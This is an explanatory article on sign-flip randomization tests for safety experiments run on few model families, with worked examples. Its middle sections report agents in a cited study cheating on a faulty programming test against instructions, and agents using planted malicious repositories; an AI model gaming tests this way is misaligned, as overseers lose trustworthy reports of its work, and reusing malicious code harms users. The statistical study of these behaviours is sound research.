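# Few-cluster randomization tests for safety interventions tested on a handful of model families or labs

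## Why thousands of prompts can amount to six observations

A few-cluster randomization test is a statistical test for experiments whose data fall into a small number of independent groups, called clusters. Observations in the same cluster may depend on one another, but the analysis treats them as independent of observations in other clusters. In AI safety research, the clusters are usually model families, meaning models that share a developer and a line of descent in weights, data or training method. They can also be whole developers, or the domains in which people deploy a model. The number of clusters, written q, is often between five and ten, because few organisations train such models. A researcher with a modest budget can still run thousands of prompts, and for some questions these count as thousands of observations. But when the question is whether an intervention works across model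 families, thousands of prompts run on six families may amount to only six observations.

### From prompts to family effects

A safety intervention is a change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to reduce harmful behaviour. It may be an added instruction, a training method or a filter on the output. To measure its effect, researchers run a model on the same test cases with and without the intervention. The harmful-behaviour rate is the share of runs in each condition in which the model does the harmful thing. The family effect is the rate without the intervention minus the rate with it, so a positive number means the intervention helped.

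*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on risks from current models, has a simple example. It tested AI agents on 371 tasks in which the agent searched for outside code and found a repository containing planted malicious code. A judge model marked the run as unsafe if the agent used the repository. The report then added a safety reminder to the prompt, telling the agent to treat downloaded code and self-made tools as potentially unsafe, and measured the rate of unsafe runs again.

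| Model | Unsafe without reminder (%) | Unsafe with reminder (%) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 94.99 | 2.68 | 92.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.19 | 3.14 | 83.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.74 | 20.83 | 62.91 |
| GLM-4.7 | 93.31 | 60.28 | 33.03 |
| Qwen3-max | 94.14 | 64.54 | 29.60 |
| Grok-4 | 94.44 | 69.99 | 24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.11 | 65.53 | 16.58 |
| Doubao-seed-1-8 | 88.35 | 83.03 | 5.32 |
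| Kimi-K2 | 88.24 | 86.82 | 1.42 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88.97 | 89.16 | −0.19 |

The roughly 7,400 runs behind this table reduce to ten effects, or arguably nine, since ByteDance made both Doubao and Seed-OSS. Averaging the two ByteDance models into one effect gives a mean of 38.4 points across the nine developers, with a standard deviation of 33.4 points (calculated for this reference).

Researchers usually use a hypothesis test to decide whether an average like that could be an accident. The test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim such as "the reminder changes nothing", which the researcher hopes the data will contradict. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The level is the false-positive rate the researcher will tolerate, usually 5%, and the researcher rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is no larger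 than the level. Power is the probability that the test rejects a false null hypothesis, and it grows with the size of the real effect.

All of this depends on counting the independent observations correctly. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on the use of language models in psychology, warns against treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 participants, which makes the confidence interval far too narrow. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, uses the standard name for this mistake, pseudoreplication, and states that the model is the experimental unit when several models are compared. Individual responses are only the units of observation.

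### Two sources of variation

The effect measured in one model family is uncertain because different prompts, or different answers to the same prompts, would have given a slightly different number. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides this uncertainty into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the different answers a model gives to the same question. Wang found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise in comparisons between pairs of models, so averaging several answers per question often helps. Adding more questions reduces both kinds of noise.

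More prompts do not reduce the variation between families. With 371 cases per condition, each effect in the table has a sampling error of only about 1.4 to 3.2 points (calculated for this reference, treating the two conditions as independent samples), so the gap between Gemini-3-Pro at 92 points and Kimi-K2 at 1 point is real. The reminder works on Gemini-3-Pro and does almost nothing for Kimi-K2, and more prompts would only measure that difference more precisely. In a smaller experiment in the same technical report, within-family noise dominates. The agents reused tools they had made themselves, and each model faced only 25 cases. Kimi-K2 did 12 points worse with the reminder, but that is a difference of only three cases, and the sampling error is about 14 points.

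A formula puts the two sources together. Suppose that each family has a true effect, the one that an unlimited supply of prompts would reveal, and that these true effects have a standard deviation of τ across families. With n prompts per family, the measured effect misses the true one by a sampling error with variance σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation, within a family, of the prompt-by-prompt difference between the two conditions. The variances add, so one measured family effect has variance τ² + σ²/n. Averaging over q independent families divides this by q. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the thing it estimates, is the square root:

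SE = √( τ²/q + σ²/(qn) )

*Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials* (Raudenbush and Liu, 2000) gives the same result for trials run at several clinics or schools. These trials split the n people at each site between two treatment arms, so 4σ² replaces σ² in the formula above.

The number of prompts appears only in the second term. With τ = 20 points, q = 6 and, for illustration, σ = 60 points, the standard error is 9.5 points with 25 prompts per family, 8.5 with 100 and 8.2 with 1,000. More prompts barely reduce it further, because the first term alone sets a minimum of 20/√6, or 8.16 points. Adding six more families reduces it much more. Twelve families with 100 prompts each (1,200 in total) give a standard error of 6.0 points, while six families with 10,000 prompts each (60,000 in total) give 8.2.

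Researchers normally give every family the same prompts, so an unlucky selection of prompts affects all the families, and averaging over families does not remove the resulting error. Using more prompts (a larger n) reduces that error but does not lower the floor. The τ²/q term belongs in the formula when the six families represent a wider population, but it drops out if the claim is only about those six.

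Raudenbush and Liu compared how statistical power grows in two designs that both end with 1,600 people. The first keeps the number of sites at four and increases the number of people per site to 400. The second keeps 20 people per site and increases the number of sites to 80. Power climbs towards 100% in the second design, but in the first it levels off below 100%, as it always will unless the treatment effect is identical at every site.

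Survey statisticians express the same loss as Leslie Kish's design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where ρ is the correlation between observations in one cluster. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies this formula to model evaluation. In the example above ρ is 0.1, so 6,000 prompts from six families carry about as much information on the average effect as 59 prompts from 59 different families. That is more than six, but it somewhat overstates the study's evidence, because once n is large the researcher knows six family effects almost exactly, and those six numbers are the only evidence on how much the effect varies between families.

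The reminder experiment shows the size of the error in practice. If an analyst treats all the runs as independent, the standard error of the average effect is about 1 point. If the analyst computes it from the nine developer effects, it is 11.1 points. (Both figures are calculations for this reference.)

### What clustered standard errors do

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, to model evaluation. The paper treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The ordinary standard error is calculated from the spread of the scores and assumes that the draws are independent. Often they are not, because a reading-comprehension test has several questions on each passage, or a multilingual test has the same question in many languages. Miller's formula takes every pair of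 questions in the same group, multiplies their deviations from the average score, and adds the sum of these products to the variance. If a model always gets the questions in a group all right or all wrong, the group counts as a single observation, and if its results on them are unrelated, the correction disappears. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

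Work published in 2026 extends this to larger sets of models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to all the scores from six language models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed at the 5% level, and three still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that resamples whole groups of questions or repeated answers. *New Report*, an overview from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, using data from 22 models.

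All of this work treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. Mandujano Reyes explicitly treats the questions and their groups as random effects and the model as a fixed effect, so the analysis concerns only the six models listed. A standard error clustered this way shows whether a difference would hold up on new questions, but not whether an intervention would work on a seventh model family, because the calculation leaves out how the effect varies between families. For example, clustering the Kimi-K2 runs by type of malicious repository would tell an analyst nothing about Gemini-3-Pro.

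Using families as the clusters in the same formula is only a partial fix, because the formula relies on having many clusters. With few, it tends to understate the variance. Didenko and colleagues put the real false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8–12% for panels of 11 to 20 models. With fewer than five independent models, Lin would treat the results as essentially descriptive and base any generalisation on the sample of questions, which is large. That is sound advice for describing the models tested, but it does not help a developer who must decide whether to adopt the intervention in a model that was not in the study.

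### Twenty thousand agents, two developers

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how far apart the two counts can be. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a model session that submitted work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed, and instructions that forbade any workaround. Agents could submit correct code, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected. In one experiment with teams, 4% of agents cheated when their teammates' record held only honest work, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the record marked as accepted.

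The agents ran on six commercial models from two developers, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. One model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounts for the first fourteen experiments and more than 16,000 of the agents. All five OpenAI models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Vaid also collected single replies from two small open models, which showed the same pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

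Vaid's main pooled estimate is an odds ratio of 119 (95% confidence interval 72 to 197), meaning that the odds of cheating were 119 times as high among agents who had seen an accepted cheat. The regression gives each combination of experiment and model its own base rate of cheating but assumes one common effect of exposure (τ = 0 in the notation above). The interval is therefore a fair measure of uncertainty about agents and programming problems, but is of little use for predicting the effect on the next developer's model. A second analysis that lets the effect vary gave an odds ratio of 63. The analysis plan also excluded any combination in which no agent cheated in either condition, as was the case for Claude Opus 5.5.

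Some of the experiments tested what amounts to a safety intervention. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, cheating fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. All those agents used gpt-5.6-luna, so the experiment gives only one family effect, a drop of 43 percentage points. Another experiment, on three models, added a note to the record saying that the test was faulty. Cheating fell by 42 points for gpt-4.1, 29 for gpt-5.6-terra and 14 for gpt-5.6-luna, so the effect varied threefold among one company's models. The evidence that cheating spreads among agents of the kind Vaid tested most is still overwhelming. Vaid notes that the study had only one Anthropic model and calls for comparisons of models trained under different regimes.

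### Two designs

Two kinds of field experiment are easy to confuse, and the difference between them also applies to AI models. EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, explains it with schools in its guide *10 Things to Know About Multisite or Block-Randomized Trials*. In a multisite trial, every school has some pupils who receive the new programme and some who do not. In a cluster-randomized trial, whole schools either receive it or go without.

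The safety reminder is an example of the first design. Each family was tested with and without it, so each served as its own comparison. Without the reminder, the unsafe rate was 94% for Grok-4 and 82% for MiniMax-M2.1, but measuring the change within each family removes that baseline difference. The result is q family effects, to which a sign-flip test applies directly. The test compares their average with the averages under every possible combination of sign flips.

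The second design is for interventions that an outsider cannot switch off, such as the way a company trains its models. Some developers have the intervention and others do not, so each contributes one harmful-behaviour rate and no family effect. The researcher compares the two groups' rates, and the natural test is a permutation test. Every other difference between the developers stays in the comparison. If their rates differ for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing three developers with three others gives a standard error of 16.3 points even with unlimited prompts, twice the floor for six families in the first design. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, but the study has only one developer on each side to test that idea.

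## How the sign-flip test works

The sign-flip test uses only the q family effects. Suppose the intervention does nothing, but one family shows a 12-point drop in harmful behaviour. That drop is noise, and if the noise is symmetric, a 12-point rise was just as likely. The test therefore computes the average effect under every combination of signs. If very few combinations give an average as far from zero as the observed one, chance is a poor explanation of the result.

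### The procedure

1. Compute one effect for each family, using only that family's data.
2. Average the q effects.
3. List all 2^q ways of putting a plus or a minus sign on the sizes of the effects, and compute the average for each. The observed pattern of signs is one of them.
4. The two-sided p-value is the share of patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction. The one-sided p-value counts only the patterns whose average is at least as large as the observed one.
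5. Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is no larger than the chosen level.

Cai, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, set out these steps for regression analysis. The first step is to run a separate regression in each cluster, so a family effect can be a coefficient that adjusts for the type of prompt, for example, as well as a simple difference between two rates. After that step the analyst no longer needs the raw data. They warn against using a full-sample estimate in the first step. If an analyst measured each family against a baseline pooled over all the families, an error in that baseline would enter every effect, and the effects would no longer be independent.

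In an invented example, three families have effects of 6, 3 and −1 points, which add up to 8. Sums rank the sign patterns in the same order as averages, so there is no need to divide by three.

| Sign on 6 | Sign on 3 | Sign on 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 10 |
| + | + | − | 8 (observed) |
| + | − | + | 4 |
| + | − | − | 2 |
| − | + | + | −2 |
| − | + | − | −4 |
| − | − | + | −8 |
| − | − | − | −10 |

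Two of the eight patterns give a sum of 8 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 2/8. Another two give a sum of −8 or less, which makes the two-sided p-value 4/8. Flipping every sign in a pattern reverses the sign of its sum, so the two-sided p-value is always twice the one-sided one when the observed average is positive.

The first test of this kind appeared in 1935. Fisher, in *The Design of Experiments*, applied it to 15 pairs of maize plants that Charles Darwin had grown, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant. The differences in height added up to 314 eighths of an inch in favour of the cross-fertilised plants. Of the 32,768 possible sign patterns, 863 give a sum of 314 or more, so the two-sided p-value is 5.3%. Fisher's justification for flipping the signs was physical. If the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which plant of a pair goes in which position, then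 any advantage of one position over the other is equally likely to count for or against cross-fertilisation. (Darwin had not done this, which Fisher called the one flaw in the procedure.)

Pitman's *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference* calls this the closed form of the test, because the probabilities come entirely from the random labelling of the observed numbers. In the open form, the numbers are a sample from a population that is symmetric about zero under the null hypothesis. The arithmetic is the same in both forms, but tests on model families are normally open, so their validity depends on whether the family effects are symmetric.

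### The safety reminder, developer by developer

The safety-reminder experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covered tool reuse as well as outside code. In the tool-reuse tasks, an agent wrote and stored a tool for an ordinary task, then faced a similar task in a sensitive setting. A run counted as unsafe if the agent reused its tool and the judge model found the outcome unsafe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an earlier study of both risks, notes that such a tool can be dangerous if, for example, it has passwords written directly into its code.

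The table gives the effects on both kinds of task, again with ByteDance's two models averaged into one.

| Developer | Outside code (points) | Tool reuse (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 92.31 | 40 |
| Anthropic | 83.05 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 62.91 | 4 |
| Zhipu AI | 33.03 | 12 |
| Alibaba | 29.60 | 8 |
| xAI | 24.45 | 16 |
| MiniMax | 16.58 | 4 |
| ByteDance (two models) | 2.57 | 4 |
| Moonshot | 1.42 | −12 |
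| Mean | 38.4 | 8.4 |

With nine developers there are 2⁹ = 512 sign patterns. (All the p-values and intervals for these data are calculations for this reference.)

For outside code, all nine effects are positive. Making any of them negative lowers the sum, so only the observed pattern and the one with nine minus signs give a sum this far from zero. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/512, or 0.004.

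This p-value would be the same if all nine effects had been one point each. It is strong evidence against the null hypothesis, but it does not show whether the reminder works well enough. With the reminder in place, seven of the ten models still used the malicious repository in more than 60% of cases. The technical report calls the protection from such reminders superficial, which is consistent with a p-value of 0.004.

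The tool-reuse effects take more counting, but Pitman's method makes it possible by hand. Add up the sizes of the effects, ignoring their signs, which gives 100. Giving some of them a minus sign lowers the sum by twice their total, so a pattern whose negative sizes total V has a sum of 100 − 2V. In the observed pattern only Moonshot's 12 is negative, and the sum is 100 − 24 = 76. The patterns that reach 76 or more are therefore those with V of 12 or less. Leaving Anthropic's zero aside for the moment, the sizes are 4, 4, 4, 8, 12, 12, 16 and 40, and these combinations qualify:

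| Sizes with a minus sign | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One size: 4, 4, 4, 8, 12 or 12 | 6 |
| Two sizes: 4 + 4 | 3 |
| Two sizes: 4 + 8 | 3 |
| Three sizes: 4 + 4 + 4 | 1 |
| Total | 14 |

Flipping the sign of Anthropic's zero doesn't change the sum, so the count doubles to 28. The one-sided p-value is 28/512 = 0.055 and the two-sided p-value is 56/512 = 0.109, both above 5%. The two-sided test makes more sense here because a reminder could conceivably make an agent less safe.

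Google's reduction of 40 points is more than half of the total of 76, but the p-value would be the same if it had been 16 points, because both sizes are too big to appear in any combination totalling 12 or less. Moonshot's negative effect affects the p-value much more. Its model, Kimi-K2, had ten unsafe runs out of 25 without the reminder and 13 with it. If it had had ten both times, Moonshot's effect would have been zero, none would have been negative, and the two-sided p-value would have been 8/512, or 0.016, which is well below the 5% level. With the three extra unsafe runs, the result misses that level.

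### Ties and zeros

Each model faced 25 tool-reuse cases, so every rate is a multiple of four percentage points and many patterns have the same sum. Of the 28 patterns counted above, 16 have a sum greater than 76 and 12, including the observed pattern, have a sum of exactly 76. All the ties belong in the count because the p-value is the share of patterns at least as extreme as the observed one. If the analyst left them out, the one-sided p-value for tool reuse would fall to 16/512 = 0.031, and the p-value for outside code would be zero, which makes no sense for a test with only 512 possible outcomes. Some statisticians count half of the ties, which would give 22/512 = 0.043 here, but the false-positive rate would no longer be guaranteed to stay below the significance level.

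Software can also miss ties. Computers store most decimal fractions with a tiny rounding error, so two sums that should be equal may differ in the sixteenth digit. Working in whole numbers of cases avoids this, as does treating sums that differ by a very small amount as equal.

An effect of exactly zero has no sign to flip. Pitman discards zeros in a rank-based version of the test because they give no evidence either way. In the version based on averages, keeping or dropping them gives the same p-value, here 28/512 with the zero and 14/256 without it. But a zero makes the test less sensitive. With one zero among nine effects, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 4/512, the same as with eight families. The zero also has to stay in the estimate of the average effect. Anthropic's model was unsafe in 40% of the tool-reuse cases with and without the reminder, and dropping that zero would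 raise the average reduction from 8.4 points to 9.5.

### Why the false-positive rate stays below the level

The sign-flip test is exact, meaning that its guarantee holds for any number of families without a large-sample approximation. The guarantee holds if, under the null hypothesis, the family effects are independent and each is symmetric about zero.

With the sizes of the nine effects held fixed, only their signs can vary. Under the two assumptions, each sign is a fair coin toss, so the 512 patterns are equally likely, and the observed pattern is a random draw from them. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis only when the draw is one of the patterns with a p-value of 5% or less. There can be at most 25 of these, because 5% of 512 is 25.6. So whatever the sizes are, the chance of drawing one is at most 25/512, which is less than 5%.

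The same argument in symbols is due to Wassily Hoeffding. Write x = (x₁, …, x_q) for the effects, g = (g₁, …, g_q) for a list of signs, each +1 or −1, and gx for the effects after the flips, (g₁x₁, …, g_qx_q). Let M = 2^q be the number of sign lists, α the level, and T(x) the distance of the average from zero. The p-value is

p(x) = (number of g with T(gx) ≥ T(x)) / M

Let φ(x) be 1 if p(x) ≤ α, so that the analyst rejects, and 0 otherwise.

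First, hold x fixed and apply the test to each of the M flipped data sets gx. Flipping the signs of any of them produces the same M data sets again, so every p-value comes from the same list of M averages. Suppose K of the data sets lead to rejection, and pick the one among them whose average is closest to zero. All K have averages at least as far from zero as this one, so its p-value is at least K/M. But it leads to rejection, so its p-value is at most α. It follows that K ≤ Mα, or

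Σ_g φ(gx) ≤ Mα

This holds for any numbers at all and uses no assumption about probability. Now replace x with the random effects X and take expected values on both sides:

Σ_g E[φ(gX)] ≤ Mα

If the effects are independent and symmetric about zero, gX has the same distribution as X for every g. Each of the M terms on the left therefore equals E[φ(X)], the probability of rejection. So M·E[φ(X)] ≤ Mα, which means the false-positive rate is at most α.

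Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, prove a slightly sharper version, in which the analyst sometimes rejects at random so that the false-positive rate equals α instead of staying below it. With the tool-reuse sizes, 16 of the 512 patterns have sums further from zero than 84, and another 16 have sums of exactly 84 or −84. Rejecting for all 32 would exceed the allowance of 25.6 patterns, so the ordinary test rejects for only the first 16, and its false-positive rate is 3.1%. The sharper test would also reject with probability 0.6 when the sum is exactly 84 or −84, which adds the remaining 9.6 patterns. Few researchers want a conclusion to depend on an extra random draw, and Cai and colleagues recommend the ordinary version.

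The proof doesn't require the effects to be normally distributed or equally variable across families. It also uses no special property of T, so the test would still be exact with the median in place of the average. The choice of T affects only the power. *The Large-Sample Power of Tests Based on Permutations of Observations* (Hoeffding, 1952) showed that, under general conditions, tests of this kind are as powerful in large samples as the corresponding standard tests, but this gives little assurance about power with nine families.

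Independence between families allows the analyst to flip one family's sign and leave the others alone. Suppose two models share so much training data that their errors always go in the same direction. Then patterns in which the two have opposite signs cannot occur, so the patterns are not equally likely and the last step of the proof fails.

### Standard errors and weights

Statisticians usually divide an average by its estimated standard error before testing it, a step they call studentizing. In the sign-flip test it changes nothing. Let V now stand for the average of the squared effects. Cai and colleagues show that the studentized statistic for the sign list g is

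√q · T(gx) / √(V − T(gx)²)

Flipping a sign does not change a square, so V is the same for every pattern, and the whole expression increases whenever T(gx) increases. The patterns therefore stay in the same order and the p-value does not change. (Looking up the studentized average in a table of Student's t distribution is a different test, with different assumptions.)

The choice of weights can change the p-value. Cai and colleagues multiply each cluster's estimate by the square root of its number of observations, so larger clusters count for more. This makes no difference when every family has the same number of prompts. In the reminder experiment, ByteDance has two models and therefore twice as many cases, so its effect would get a weight of √2. The count of patterns for tool reuse then falls from 28 to 24, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.094 and a one-sided p-value of 0.047. The test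 is exact with either set of weights, but not if the analyst tries both and reports the smaller p-value, so researchers should choose the weights before seeing the results. Equal weights are the natural choice when the question is about the average developer.

### A confidence interval from the same test

A p-value for "no effect" gives little information about how large the effect might be. To test whether the effect could be 10 points, the analyst subtracts 10 from every family effect and runs the sign-flip test on the results. The confidence interval contains every value the analyst cannot reject this way, which statisticians call inverting the test. This method assumes that the family effects are symmetric about one common value, which the interval is meant to contain.

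With equal weights the interval has a simple form. Let λ be a candidate value below the observed average. Flipping the signs of a set A of families lowers the sum of the differences xⱼ − λ by twice the part of the sum that comes from A. The flipped sum is therefore at least as large as the original one exactly when that part is zero or negative, which means that the average effect in A is no larger than λ. Counting the patterns has become a matter of counting subsets of families:

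p(λ) = 2 × (1 + number of subsets with an average of λ or less) / 2^q

The 1 is for the pattern with no flips, and the 2 is for the opposite patterns. As λ rises towards the observed average, the number of subsets never falls, so neither does the p-value. Above the observed average, the same formula applies with "or more" in place of "or less".

Nine developers form 511 non-empty subsets. The analyst rejects λ when p(λ) is at most 0.05, which requires 1 plus the number of subsets counted in p(λ) to be at most 12.8. The analyst therefore rejects λ when that count is 11 or lower, so the interval runs from the 12th smallest subset average to the 12th largest. For outside code, the 12 smallest averages are 1.4, 2.0, 2.6, 6.9, 9.0, 9.5, 9.6, 11.2, 11.3, 12.3, 12.5 and 12.9 points, and the last is the average effect for Moonshot and xAI. The 12 largest are 92.3, 87.7, 83.1, 79.4, 77.6, 73.0, 69.5,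 68.3, 67.8, 67.0, 66.6 and 65.7 points, and the last is the average effect for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The 95% confidence interval is 12.9 to 65.7 points, and the mean is 38.4.

The exact coverage is slightly higher than 95%. Hartigan (1969) studied sets of subsample estimates that, when sorted, divide the number line into gaps that are equally likely to contain the true value. Subset averages have this property when the effects are independent, continuous and symmetric about the true value. The 511 averages create 512 gaps, counting the two open ends. Twelve gaps lie below the interval and 12 above it, so the interval misses the true value with probability 24/512, or 4.7%.

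The rule also reproduces an interval that Pitman found by trial and error. For the eight differences −94, −27, 4, 6, 19, 20, 23 and 24, he arrived at −38⅓ to 22, which are the sixth smallest and sixth largest subset averages. This interval extends 35 units below the mean of −3.1 and 25 above it, whereas the usual interval, the mean plus or minus a margin, is always symmetric. With unequal weights, the ends are no longer plain subset averages, but Cai and colleagues prove that the values an analyst cannot reject still form a single interval, and they give formulas for its ends.

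The interval estimates the centre of the family effects and does not predict where an individual family's effect will fall. On outside code, four of the nine developers' effects are below 12.9 or above 65.7, the ends of the interval. For tool reuse, the mean is 8.4 points and the interval runs from −1.3 to 20. Those data are compatible with a reminder that cuts the rate of unsafe behaviour by 20 percentage points, has no effect, or increases the rate very slightly.

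## What five to ten families can and cannot show

Some experiments cover far fewer than nine developers. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) measures how often coding agents write working, secure programs. In one experiment, the researchers added a sentence asking for secure code to all 450 tasks and reran four models, each from a different developer. For three of the four, the share of tasks with working, secure code rose by 15 to 21 percentage points. In a sign-flip test across developers, four developers allow only 16 sign patterns, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. The test could not have reached the 5% level even if all four models had improved by 50 points.

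### The smallest possible p-value

The observed pattern always counts towards the p-value, and in a two-sided test its exact opposite also counts. The two-sided p-value therefore cannot be smaller than 2/2^q, however large the effects are.

| Families | Smallest two-sided p-value | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
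| 9 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

With five families, no result can be significant at 5% in a two-sided test. No candidate value for the effect can be rejected, so the 95% confidence interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, which is also what Cai and colleagues' formulas give. Five families are enough for a test at the 10% level, and the range from the smallest effect to the largest is a 93.75% confidence interval.

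Medical researchers work with the same minimum. *School-Based Sexual and Reproductive Health Services for Prevention of Adolescent Pregnancy*, a trial in Ugandan schools, cites a rule that a matched design needs at least six pairs of clusters. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) suggests that other methods may be preferable below six, but notes that their power is hard to compare because they rely on different assumptions.

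A one-sided test can reach significance at the 5% level with five families if all five effects are positive. Whether the test is legitimate depends on the question and on when the researcher chose it. *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* accepts one-sided tests when only one direction matters, and asks researchers to state the choice in advance. *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test* argues that a two-sided test is inconsistent with a directional hypothesis, and cites reviews in which over 90% of about 2,700 published hypotheses were directional.

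A developer deciding whether to adopt a safety reminder has a good case for a one-sided test, because they would reject the reminder whether it does nothing or makes the model worse. A researcher studying how reminders affect models has a weaker case, because a reminder that makes models worse is an important finding. Both have to choose the test before seeing the data. *The Search for Significance* points out that readers cannot verify this, so researchers may switch to a one-sided test when the two-sided result is not significant. Someone who tests five families, picks the direction after seeing the effects, and then reports a one-sided p-value of 0.031 has a false-positive rate of 6.25%.

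### How many families may disagree

With six or more families, whether the analyst can reject the null hypothesis depends on how much the families disagree. Suppose the average effect is positive, and call a family an exception if its effect is negative. As in the tool-reuse example, the analyst counts the sign patterns in which the sizes of the negative effects add up to no more than the total size of the observed exceptions.

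With six families, a result can be significant at the 5% level only if all six effects have the same sign. Five percent of the 64 sign patterns is 3.2, and patterns come in opposite pairs, so at most two can have a sum at least as large as the observed one in absolute value. The observed pattern and its opposite are already two. If the effects differ in sign, the pattern that makes them all positive has a larger sum, so it and its opposite also count, and the p-value is at least 4/64, or 0.0625.

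With seven families, 5% of the 128 sign patterns is 6.4, so a result is significant only if at most three patterns in each direction have sums at least as large as the observed one. The three largest sums always come from the same patterns: no minus signs, a minus on only the smallest effect, and a minus on only the second smallest. These give p-values of 0.016, 0.031 and 0.047. If the exception is the third smallest effect or larger, or if there are two exceptions, at least four patterns count in each direction and the p-value is at least 0.0625. A significant result with seven families can therefore include at most one exception, and its effect must be one of the two smallest in size.

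The same counting gives the rules for larger numbers of families (calculated for this reference, assuming no ties or zeros).

| Families | Patterns allowed in each direction | A single exception is always acceptable if it is among the | Most exceptions ever acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 smallest | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 smallest | 2 |
| 9 | 12 | 4 smallest | 3 |
| 10 | 25 | 5 smallest | 4 |

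The last column is for the most favourable case, in which the exceptions are tiny and the other effects are large. When all the effects are about the same size, the same number of exceptions gives a larger p-value. One exception among eight equal effects gives a p-value of 0.070, one among nine gives 0.039, and two among ten give 0.109.

The confidence intervals follow from the same allowances. With nine developers, the interval ran from the 12th smallest subset average to the 12th largest. With six families, it runs from the smallest subset average to the largest, which are the smallest and largest effects. With seven, the lower end is the second smallest effect or the midpoint between the smallest and third smallest, whichever is lower, and the upper end mirrors this.

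An interval from six families depends heavily on which six they are. On outside code, the six developers with the largest effects give an interval of 24.5 to 92.3 points, and the six with the smallest give 1.4 to 33.0. Both sets have a p-value of 0.031.

### Power

With six families, the power of the two-sided test is the probability that all six effects have the same sign. Lau (2025), in *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test*, derives this as a sum of two products, one for all the effects being positive and one for all being negative. If the real effect is positive, the second product is at most 1/2^q and usually negligible. For normally distributed family effects with mean μ and standard deviation s, this leaves

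power ≈ Φ(μ/s)⁶

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When the mean effect equals the spread between families, each effect has an 84% chance of being positive, and 0.84 to the sixth power is about 35%. The column for seven families includes the cases with one acceptable exception. (The power figures here and below are calculations for this reference.)

| Mean effect divided by spread | Six families | Seven families |
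|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 66% | 88% |
| 2 | 87% | 98% |

The usual target of 80% power requires a mean effect of about 1.8 times the spread with six families, and about 1.3 times with seven. The seventh family lowers the requirement this much partly because the effects no longer all have to go in the same direction.

Under unanimity, one badly measured family can greatly reduce power. Lau's formula allows each cluster its own level of noise. With six families at a ratio of 2, power is 87%, but it falls to 62% if the researcher runs so few prompts on one family that its ratio is only 0.5.

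More prompts reduce only the part of the spread that comes from sampling. In the earlier example, true effects vary between families with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the prompt-level standard deviation is 60. If the mean effect is 20 points, power with six families is 27% at 25 prompts per family, 33% at 100 and 35% at 1,000, and it stays at 35% however many more are added. Seven families with 25 prompts each, 175 in all, have a power of 45%.

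Trials that assign whole clusters to each arm have a similar limit. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* considers trials with five clusters per arm and an effect of half a standard deviation. Such a trial cannot reach 80% power if the correlation within clusters is above 0.079, even with infinitely many people in each cluster.

Power calculations that assume normally distributed effects can be inaccurate for a particular experiment. For outside code, the mean effect was 1.15 times the standard deviation, which under that assumption implies a power of about 45% with six families. But all nine developers had positive effects, so any six of them would have given a significant result. The standard deviation was large because the reminder worked extremely well on three models, which spread out the effects without making any of them negative. For planning, it is more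 useful to estimate the chance that a new family's measured effect will be positive. If that chance is 95%, six families will all have positive effects 74% of the time.

### Several outcomes

Researchers often measure several kinds of harmful behaviour, and each extra test is another chance of a false positive. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For five outcomes at an overall level of 5%, each test has a level of 1%. The smallest possible p-value with seven families is 0.016, so no result can be significant at that level. With eight families it is 0.008, so a result can be significant, but only if all eight effects have the same sign. The power for each outcome is then 25% when the mean effect equals the spread, and 58% when it is 1.5 times the spread. At an overall level of 5%, the maximum number of outcomes is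 one with six families, three with seven, six with eight, 12 with nine and 25 with ten.

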